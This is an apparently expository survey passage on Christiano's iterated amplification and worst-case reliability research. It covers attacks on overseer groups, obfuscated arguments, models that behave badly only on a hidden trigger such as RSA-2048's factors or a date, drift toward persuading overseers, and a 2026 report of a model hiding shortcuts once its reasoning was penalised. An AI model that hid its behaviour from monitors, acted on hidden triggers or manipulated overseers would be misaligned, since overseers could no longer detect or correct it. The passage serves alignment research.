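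He had posed the problem in October 2016, and by April 2018 he had published a fuller argument that a solution was likely to exist. Let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest input that corrupts one person, and let k⁰ be the complexity of the questions that are too simple to split further. If k⁰ is less than kᴬ, the group can split any more complex input until every piece falls below kᴬ, where every piece is safe. The simplest attack on the group must then be more complex than the simplest attack on a member. Groups made of groups would be harder still to attack, until no feasible input would work. Christiano listed five things that this argument requires:

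1. a procedure for breaking questions down;
2. a suitable measure of complexity;
3. an argument that every question above k⁰ breaks into strictly simpler pieces;
4. an argument that every question below k⁰ is safe;
5. an argument that the group is corrigible if all its members are.

For the first, he proposed meta-execution, a procedure in which no member looks at the whole input. Suppose a person fails whenever they see the phrase "not playing solitaire". Under meta-execution, that person would receive only a message like "the sentence with the list of words x", where x points to other copies, each of whom has seen one word and can answer questions about it. The group could work out what the sentence means without anyone reading all of it.

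Christiano measured a question's complexity by how unlikely he would be to think of it if asked to pick a question at random. If he picks question Q with probability μ(Q), its complexity is k(Q) = −log μ(Q). He supposed that half the time he would think of another question and choose one of its N sub-questions at random. The probability of a sub-question Q′ is then at least the sum of the probabilities of the questions it could come from, divided by 2N. A sub-question that could come from many questions therefore has a high probability. For instance, "When did this happen?" could come from a question about the Great Depression or one about the Spanish flu. Q′ is simpler than the question it came from as long as that question's probability is less than 1/(2N) of the sum. With 16 sub-questions the limit is 1/32, so each sub-question must lose about five bits of information about the original.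 Christiano was sure that this was not the right definition and hoped for a better one.

The fourth requirement can be tested. Someone who writes a question every 30 seconds during working hours produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce 2 million. Christiano thought a deliberate search would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling, so a small team could check the equivalent of 100 million (10⁸) random questions. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ questions would contain no attack, but unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰.

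In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, William Saunders (2018) calculated that those limits, from 10⁸ to 10³⁰, would let a person see only about 10 to 38 words of typical English, or 6 to 24 pixels of a coarse grey image. Saunders called someone who works under this restriction a low-bandwidth overseer, in contrast to a high-bandwidth overseer, who may spend between 15 minutes and a day on whatever material arrives. Many readers had the high-bandwidth overseer in mind when they judged the scheme plausible, while Christiano's own confidence applied mainly to the low-bandwidth one.

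### What the pieces leave out

Some human abilities seem to work only on whole inputs. Dai's example is a fluent translator, who has learned a great deal from examples but can use that knowledge only by reading a sentence and translating it. Christiano proposed to split such tasks anyway and accept the loss. After enough rounds, the group might know no French and could only recommend consulting a dictionary. He cared whether this "impoverished overseer" was still universal, so that a large enough group could learn French again from outside sources.

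Dai argued that the same loss would affect corrigibility. People consider the whole situation when they work out what a request means, or balance what someone asked for against what that person would object to, and they don't know exactly how they do it. An overseer who sees ten words at a time would take instructions too literally, without noticing that they were ambiguous. The group could try to learn the missing judgement from other people, but it would face the same choice again, because large pieces of human behaviour might carry an attack and small pieces would leave out the judgement. Dai saw no clear way to learn corrigibility safely.

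Christiano answered that most of Dai's examples, such as an AI that hacks a bank because it has misunderstood its user's morals, were failures of competence rather than corrigibility. He expected a competent AI to avoid such an obvious error. This answer helps only if a low-bandwidth group retains enough understanding to accept correction properly, which was the point in dispute. Christiano still took the objection seriously, and in *Prize for probable problems* (Christiano, 2018) he awarded Dai $5,000 of the $10,000 he had offered in March.

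Saunders, who won $2,000, offered a way to judge what a low-bandwidth group can do. If each person can receive only a fixed set of inputs, someone could record the person's answer to every input in a table and replace the person with the table. Anyone who doubts that many copies of a lookup table could do a task should also doubt that the low-bandwidth group could do it. On this view, people first have to work out explicitly how to reason, and the AI learns from that rather than learning to reason from humans. Saunders became more nervous about the scheme after seeing this.

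Christiano found the idea of such a table attractive: a small "core" of reasoning that could produce arbitrarily sophisticated thought through repeated use. He suggested that finding one would be the most valuable thing MIRI's style of research could do. He thought there was about a 50% chance that amplification, if it worked, would use a core people understood. His evidence that small pieces might be enough was slight. He had played three rounds of a game in which two players argue about what a picture shows, each supporting their claims with simpler ones, until the judge looks at a single pixel. He thought the honest player could win quite easily.

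Losing whole-input skills also makes the design less competitive. A commenter on the prize announcement objected that a rival could get a more capable system by running the same design without splitting tasks so finely. Christiano replied that he was trying to match particular training techniques, such as reinforcement learning, rather than every use of human skill. That is consistent with his benchmark, but a developer who follows the restriction could still fall behind a rival who ignores it.

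### Attacks on the group and drift over time

Showing each member only small pieces may protect the members but still leave the group open to attack. In a comment that won $3,000, Eric Langlois pointed out that meta-execution can carry out any computation a general-purpose computer can. An attacker could therefore send an input that leads the group to run a program the attacker chose, even though each member sees only harmless fragments. Hackers already take over software in a similar way, by stringing together pieces of its own code. Saunders added that members who see very little may also be worse at noticing such an attack.

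The objection is awkward because universality requires the same flexibility. A group may need to be able to carry out arbitrary computations to oversee a powerful model, but that ability may also lead it to carry out the wrong ones. Christiano later added a note to his 2016 proposal saying that the basic approach still seemed plausible but that "meta-execution on its own can't work". He did not say which argument had persuaded him.

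Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that nobody can "preserve alignment" from one model to the next over many rounds as if it were a fixed quantity. A spam filter is aligned as long as it can only sort messages. The next model has harder tasks and more options, and good behaviour on the old tasks is weak evidence of good behaviour on the new ones.

Armstrong also described how a manipulative model could develop without anyone intending it. H asks several copies for a plan and stops when one offers a plan H likes. Distillation then trains the next model to quickly produce whatever H accepts. After a few more rounds, the models may have become very good at persuading H, who by then depends on them to find out what has gone wrong. Dai pointed out that Armstrong had relied on a summary that left out corrigibility, and a corrigible model would resist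 some of this drift. But H's behaviour selects for persuasiveness, and that selection could weaken corrigibility too unless the overseers can see how each plan was made.

### Ascription universality

By January 2019, Christiano had a more precise version of the idea. In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), he asks whether a question-answering system A is better informed than any simpler computation C. This question is more useful for an overseer than whether a group can prove Fermat's last theorem, because the overseer needs to know whatever the model it is checking knows.

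The definition ascribes beliefs to both A and C. One finds out what A believes by asking it. C may not answer questions at all, so the definition covers every reasonable way of inferring beliefs from its behaviour. If C is a chess program, for example, one could assume that it is trying to win and infer which positions it considers good. A has to do at least as well as C under every such interpretation.

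"Better informed" can't mean right about everything, since C will sometimes make a lucky guess. Christiano instead judges both from the viewpoint of an observer. Let 𝔼 be the observer's expectations, 𝔼¹ those of A and 𝔼² those ascribed to C. A's beliefs dominate C's if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)].

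This means that an observer who learns both A's and C's estimates of X will adopt A's. For any fixed A, some computations are too complex for it to dominate, so Christiano lets A grow with C and writes it as A[C]. The family is ascription universal if A[C] dominates C for every C. Ideally, A[C] is only slightly more powerful than C.

Suppose C designs a computer with a hidden backdoor that would let an attacker take control of it. If A[C] is ascription universal and the backdoor would work, A[C] knows about it. C could still succeed by luck, if an assumption that A[C] considers silly turned out to be true, but the observer has no reason to expect this.

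The definition depends on who the observer is. Christiano can't regard a debate judged by Alice as universal unless he thinks that Alice knows everything he does. A group of low-bandwidth overseers fails this test, because restricting what each person sees removes knowledge that the observer has. Christiano couldn't just drop the restriction, because he thought that a person who could receive arbitrary complex inputs would probably behave badly. He suggested judging the group from an equally limited viewpoint, but acknowledged that one would still have to show that this viewpoint was good enough. He called the definition preliminary and did not claim that any practical system met it.

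### Obfuscated arguments and later work

Experiments exposed a further problem in debate, a related scheme in which two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described it as the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can build a long argument containing a mistake that neither side can find. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but can't identify a step to attack, and the judge can't tell the argument from a sound one of the same length. A tree of sub-questions in iterated amplification can go wrong in the same way, with every piece looking reasonable to the person who checks it.

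In 2021 a reader asked whether anyone was still pursuing iterated amplification. Christiano replied that it was still a plausible way to train superhuman systems but had limits. The trees could still be arbitrarily large compared with the overseer, but their size now seemed to depend on how capable the models were. These limits had led him to imitative generalisation, which searches for written background knowledge that helps people make accurate predictions. He saw this as closely related to amplification and said it didn't handle every case either. By December 2021, when Filan interviewed him, he was at the Alignment Research Center. Security amplification and meta-execution largely dropped out of discussion, and a reader who later searched LessWrong found one passing reference to either term in three years.

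The aim of helping people judge systems more capable than themselves has outlasted the particular scheme. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on technical AGI safety calls it amplified oversight and makes it a main part of the company's plan against misalignment. The paper's ideal is the judgement of someone who understands all of an AI's reasons for an output, which is close to what ascription universality requires.

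Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras addressed obfuscated arguments in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One AI, the prover, splits a claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability, so the estimator doesn't have to find the hidden mistake. The researchers proved that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as a dishonest opponent, as long as the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities.

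## Worst-case performance and malign failures

Even an overseer that understands everything a model does can judge only the behaviour it checks. Training improves a model's average performance in the situations it is trained on, but the model may still fail in a rare or new one. People can usually correct the error and retrain the model, but a powerful AI might do irreversible damage first, for instance by dismantling the process meant to correct it.

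Christiano discussed this problem in a post of 1 February 2018. He called the difficulty of optimising worst-case performance one of the most likely reasons that aligning prosaic AI might prove impossible, and he wanted to explain why he still had hope. He wrote as an outsider to the research fields involved and did not claim to propose anything new.

### Malign and benign failures

Christiano's hope depended on ruling out only some failures. In a benign failure, a system meets a situation it can't handle and performs poorly. It may act erratically or do what an attacker wants, like software with a security hole. Like human incompetence, such failures can be disastrous when the stakes are high, but they don't consistently push the world away from human values. Christiano thought eliminating them in the worst case was neither necessary nor possible.

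In a malign failure, the system stays competent but applies its intelligence to an unintended goal. These failures consistently favour whatever goals AI systems tend to pursue when they go wrong, so they threaten humanity even without any other dangerous technology. Christiano thought they were less likely than benign failures and that researchers might be able to prevent them entirely.

Some failures fall between benign and malign. If an AI searches all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies a slightly wrong prediction of someone's preferences, an innocent mistake leads it to work powerfully against what that person wants. Christiano hoped to avoid this by training for corrigibility instead of the best possible outcome, though he called that hope highly speculative.

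In July 2018 a commenter on Zhu's FAQ put the aim into a formula. Let π be the AI's policy, which chooses an action a for each observation o. Training should then maximise

𝔼[f(o, a)] − max c(o, π(o)),

where f scores ordinary performance, averaged over the situations the AI meets, and c scores how catastrophic its behaviour is in the single worst situation. Christiano hoped that a model could do its task well and still keep a wide margin from anything irreversible.

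The commenter doubted that these two terms were enough. One wrong character can crash a program, and whether a decision matters may depend on the decisions before it. An AI working to prevent nuclear war can't treat "avoid catastrophe" as a separate, limited part of the job. Christiano replied that the second term was not meant to solve this problem. He relied on the overseer to score each action in light of the others, and he was trying to prevent only what he considered alignment failures.

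The plan also needs an overseer considerably smarter than the model in training, which amplification is meant to provide. Such an overseer could plausibly recognise a malign failure from an input and the model's output. The task is then to find a model that never produces an output the overseer would call catastrophic. Christiano thought safety researchers were so pessimistic about reliability partly because they imagined people overseeing models much smarter than themselves.

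### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, a second system, the adversary, searches for inputs that make the model fail, and the model then trains on those inputs. Some failures will escape any search. Christiano supposed that the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. The 30th would take 2³⁰ seconds, about 34 years of computing time. Since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, a search a thousand times larger would find only about ten more. The world is far more complex than any training process, so the model will eventually encounter inputs that cause failures the adversary never found.

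He therefore looked for ways to make the adversary's job easier. Researchers could give it tools for reading the model's internals, or let it alter some of the model's computation directly. They could count it as a success when the adversary triggers reasoning in the model that would lead to catastrophe under other circumstances. They could also amplify the adversary, as they amplify the overseer.

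A reader of Zhu's FAQ noticed a gap in that last idea. An amplified group might be good at finding dangerous inputs for most models but fail on the one that matters, its own successor. Christiano answered that the group would face this task perhaps half the time in training, so it could not fail there and still do well on average. The reader then asked how many of the successive models had to pass, since a check that worked for 99% of them could still let a malign one through.

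Rohin Shah raised a similar problem when the post reappeared on the Alignment Forum in early 2019. He thought an adversary with enough extra information might plausibly find every important failure, but he saw no way for anyone to know that it had.

### Verification

Verification would prove that no input makes the system behave badly. Christiano thought that proving anything about an interesting model is extremely hard, and that nobody knows how to write down what the proof should establish. To make the proof easier, developers could train the model to be easy to verify, and prove only a weak property that the model satisfies by a wide margin.

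The difficulty of specification looked more like a fatal one, and he offered three partial ways round it:

- **Use a slow model of the overseer as the specification.** It would not run when the system is in use, so it could be much slower and more reliable than the system it checks. Developers would still have to trust that slow model.
- **Build up trust through amplification.** A trusted model of the person at the start gives a trusted model of the first amplified group, which can serve as the specification for the next model. The first step might be feasible with weaker models or a small range of questions.
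- **Do without a written specification.** A list showing that every input is safe would be a proof, but an impossibly long one. If the adversary may also propose certain imaginary attacks, a much shorter proof may show that no attack works. This requires a way to judge whether an imaginary attack is catastrophic.

Shah thought the specification problem ruled out verification unless researchers combined it with something else. He also expected verification to be impractically slow, because most methods assume fast and unlimited access to the specification, and consulting an overseer is slow. Christiano replied that a specification somewhat slower than the model should make verification only somewhat slower. Shah worried more that a worst-case guarantee might take orders of magnitude more queries than training does. Christiano thought this would not necessarily be true if the property was easy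 to satisfy and the task itself used most of the model's capacity. Shah agreed that the resources required were not a clear obstruction. The method therefore remains possible in principle, but there is little reason to expect it to scale.

### Transparency

Christiano used an example to explain the value of transparency, which means understanding what happens inside a model. Aliens run human evolution to produce a mathematician, then take some humans out and give them alien problems, which the humans always solve faithfully. If the aliens could read the humans' minds, they might learn that the humans cooperate only because they expect to die otherwise, and that they would behave very differently if they saw a chance to escape.

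Christiano thought researchers could find malign failures by studying a model while it handles ordinary training data, without having to imagine every future situation. His reasoning was that a malign failure requires intelligence, and gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, makes a part of the model intelligent only if that part does something during training. A malign failure must therefore use parts of the model that are active during training, but under conditions that make them behave badly.

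Shah first took this to mean that models can't behave intelligently outside their training data. Christiano explained that they can, but that the intelligent parts must have done something useful in training, and Shah accepted the clarification. The argument narrows the search but doesn't make the danger obvious, because a general ability to plan, for example, may serve a good purpose throughout training. Shah still thought transparency added safety but couldn't guarantee it, because nobody could be sure that the tools revealed every failure in a form people could understand.

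Christiano also warned that if developers repeatedly train a model against the potential failures that transparency reveals, they may remove the failures they can understand and leave the ones they can't. He advised developers who doubted their methods to treat even one visible catastrophic failure as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

### The argument over imitation

Yudkowsky thought the most interesting feature of iterated amplification was that it might avoid this search for hidden failures altogether. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, he describes the "X-and-only-X" problem. Suppose a developer wants a program that solves a Rubik's Cube (X). Running the program shows whether it does, so training can reward that directly. But the program might also manipulate a computer's memory so that the hardware sends mobile-phone signals. Checking that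 the program was optimised for X and nothing else is much harder. A careful team therefore has to solve new problems before going ahead that a careless team can skip by just training for X.

An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid the problem, because it would have only the properties that the person has. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could build one safely. He argued that an AI would have to be smarter than a human to imitate one exactly, so developers would need a dangerous superintelligence before they could build the imitation. In Go, for example, imitating a great player so well that a scholar can't tell the difference is harder than beating that player. Similarly, a human is far smarter than a pocket calculator but still needs pencil and paper to imitate one.

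Whether an inexact imitation of a human is safe depends on how it differs from the human. Yudkowsky was fairly comfortable with an AI that behaved exactly like Christiano but was five IQ points less intelligent. But an AI that people merely can't distinguish from a human could have any harmful property that they can't detect.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he wasn't relying on it. He also agreed that training for X can produce a system that pursues another goal, Y, and planned to deal with this in two steps. Informed oversight would give a smarter overseer enough insight into the model's reasoning to tell when an action had been optimised for Y, perhaps by having the model share its internal parameters with a second model that explains it. The worst-case techniques would then find situations where the model was likely to go wrong. The resulting imitations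 could "mess up all over the place", as long as they never optimised for something harmful. Christiano said he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed if either informed oversight or reliability proved impossible.

This plan is much more demanding than imitation alone, and its answer to Yudkowsky's objection depends on solutions to two problems that nobody had solved. In his summary of the exchange, Shah was somewhat optimistic about informed oversight if researchers had strong tools for interpreting models, but much less optimistic if they also needed verification.

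### The cost of a million predictors

Christiano had earlier suggested another way to imitate people safely with untrusted AIs. Developers would train a million varied predictors, hoping that at least one aimed only to predict faithfully. When the predictions differed, the developers would ask a real person and discard the predictors that did badly.

Yudkowsky estimated how much work it would take to detect a dishonest predictor. Suppose the amplified group sends a quadrillion messages and the predictor needs to corrupt only one of a billion vulnerable ones. It then has to move just 0.0001% of its probability away from the honest predictions, so each comparison with a real person lowers its odds by only about one part in a million. A million comparisons shift the odds by a factor of about 2.7, and reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 against it takes about 7 million. With a million predictors, some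 would look good by luck, which doubles the number of comparisons to 14 million. Each comparison uses a person's full day of thought, so the total is about 38,000 years of human work, plus the computation needed to run a million models instead of one.

Christiano thought better mathematics could probably reduce the number of comparisons to a small constant for each bad predictor. He fully accepted the objection about the amount of computing required, and said that even a tenfold slowdown would be almost hopeless. By the time he replied, he had become pessimistic about large ensembles, including versions that represent the predictors implicitly, and preferred the three techniques in his February post.

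### Training for X

Yudkowsky restated the disagreement in his July comments on Zhu's FAQ. He thought Christiano repeatedly reasoned "We train for X and get X", when training produces something that mostly conforms to X but is full of "weird squiggles". He meant inputs that look ordinary but break the intended behaviour, such as slightly altered photographs that make an image classifier mistake one object for another. In his view, more computing power would not remove them, and a powerful AI would produce unusual inputs in the course of its work.

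Christiano replied that developers would train the model on the unusual inputs it was actually producing. He said they needed a model that never chose actions well designed to break its training, not one that matched a complicated target exactly. He thought there was more than a one-in-three chance that alignment techniques would scale with little extra work as AI improved, and he took Yudkowsky to be more than 90% confident that they wouldn't.

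Yudkowsky's main evidence was the gap between what evolution selected humans for and the hundreds of goals they pursue. He expected a similar gap in any general intelligence produced by methods like gradient descent.

Christiano gave three reasons to doubt how much can be learned from this analogy. First, evolution involved no deliberate effort to solve the problem, whereas developers can deliberately train an AI in situations where X conflicts with other goals, or where the AI seems to be unobserved. Second, even if amplification fails, developers can use an overseer nearly as intelligent as the AI. Third, they need only something like docility, which is easier to breed for than devotion to a precise goal. He thought there was a reasonable chance that humans could already breed a race of docile superhumans with basic methods.

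The first two reasons are strong, because evolution had neither foresight nor an overseer. The third is more doubtful. Yudkowsky expected deference to break down as intelligence increased, and compared preserving it to building a superintelligence that permanently believes 51 is a prime number. Breeding animals provides little evidence about whether deference would last, since the animals never become smarter than the breeders. Christiano accepted that the evolution analogy shows the problem exists, and disputed only what it shows about how hard the problem is.

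### Relaxed adversarial training

Christiano revised his February post as "Worst-case guarantees", where the goal is for a model to always behave "acceptably". For a self-driving car, a crash is tragic but acceptable, while deliberately covering it up is not. He hoped that the distinction would be clear enough for an overseer to recognise and that behaving acceptably would not make a hard task much harder. Finding the inputs that lead a model to behave unacceptably remained difficult.

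The revision shows how hard this could be with a model that behaves badly only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody had factored. The adversary can't produce the factors, so it can't trigger the failure, but someone might publish them after the model is in use. Christiano's solution was to have the adversary only describe a situation, such as "an input that contains the factors", and let the overseer judge what the model would do there. The descriptions need limits, because no model could pass a test on "inputs that would make it want to kill everyone".

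Evan Hubinger developed this idea at OpenAI in 2019, with Christiano's guidance, in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. Hubinger proposed weighting each description by how likely it was to come true once the model was in use, which would reduce the need for strict limits.

He also calculated how much ordinary testing can establish. Suppose a model behaves acceptably in all m training steps, every step carries the same unknown risk, and all levels of risk seemed equally likely beforehand. The chance of at least one unacceptable act in n later steps is then n/(m + n + 1). That is about one half if the model is used for as many steps as it was trained, and about 1% if it is used for a hundredth as many. The calculation assumes that nothing distinguishes training from use, but a deceptive model could look for a difference as simple as the date.

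Hubinger left two main problems open. An overseer built from copies of the model may share its faults, so he suggested having earlier, trusted versions check later ones, and returning to the point where a fault first appeared. Even a sound overseer may be unable to detect a deceptive model, and solving this depended heavily on better transparency tools.

### The Redwood experiment

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes how Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, tested the basic form of adversarial training. A language model continued passages of fiction, and a second model, the classifier, rejected continuations in which someone was injured, with injury standing in for catastrophe. In the AXRP episode *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler traces the project's motivation to Christiano's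 division of alignment into the problems of judging a system's actions and preventing rare catastrophes. The experiment concentrated on preventing rare catastrophes, since readers can easily recognise an injury.

People looked for passages containing injuries that the classifier would miss. Some worked unaided, while others used a tool that highlighted the words the classifier was most sensitive to and suggested replacements. The researchers also automatically generated paraphrases of known failures, and they trained the classifier on the failures from all these methods.

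Even before any adversarial training, the classifier with a strict threshold cut the rate of injurious continuations on ordinary passages from about 2.4% to 0.003%, near the limit of what the researchers could measure. But people with the tool could find a failure in 13 minutes.

| How people searched | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
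| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

Adversarial training therefore helped against the attacks that Ziegler and colleagues trained on, without affecting ordinary performance, but it fell far short of a guarantee. In Christiano's example, each failure takes twice as long to find as the last, so fixing a single failure would achieve the same doubling. One LessWrong commenter had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude and suspected that the first doubling was the easiest. Redwood later said that the tone of its first announcement had been too positive.

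Greater capability did not remove the problem either. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that even superhuman game-playing systems such as AlphaZero are highly vulnerable to adversarial attack. This is awkward for Christiano's scheme, which was most often compared to AlphaGo Zero. However, many of these failures are benign in Christiano's sense, so they do not show that malign failures are equally hard to prevent.

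### Transparency in 2026

Christiano's warning about training away visible failures now has some experimental support. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The training made the behaviour harder to see without reliably removing it, and Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. However, written reasoning is only one source of evidence about a model, and taking a shortcut is far less serious than a malign failure.

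Research on models' internal activity has had mixed results. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey reports that Anthropic's team has shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely, which has proved difficult, towards safety work that could prove useful within 18 months. Tools that translate internal activity into text have been more successful, and Anthropic bases some of its production monitors on them, but the team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey also writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape the character of Anthropic's model Claude often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This supports Yudkowsky's doubt that training for X reliably produces X, though a failure to generalize need not be malign.
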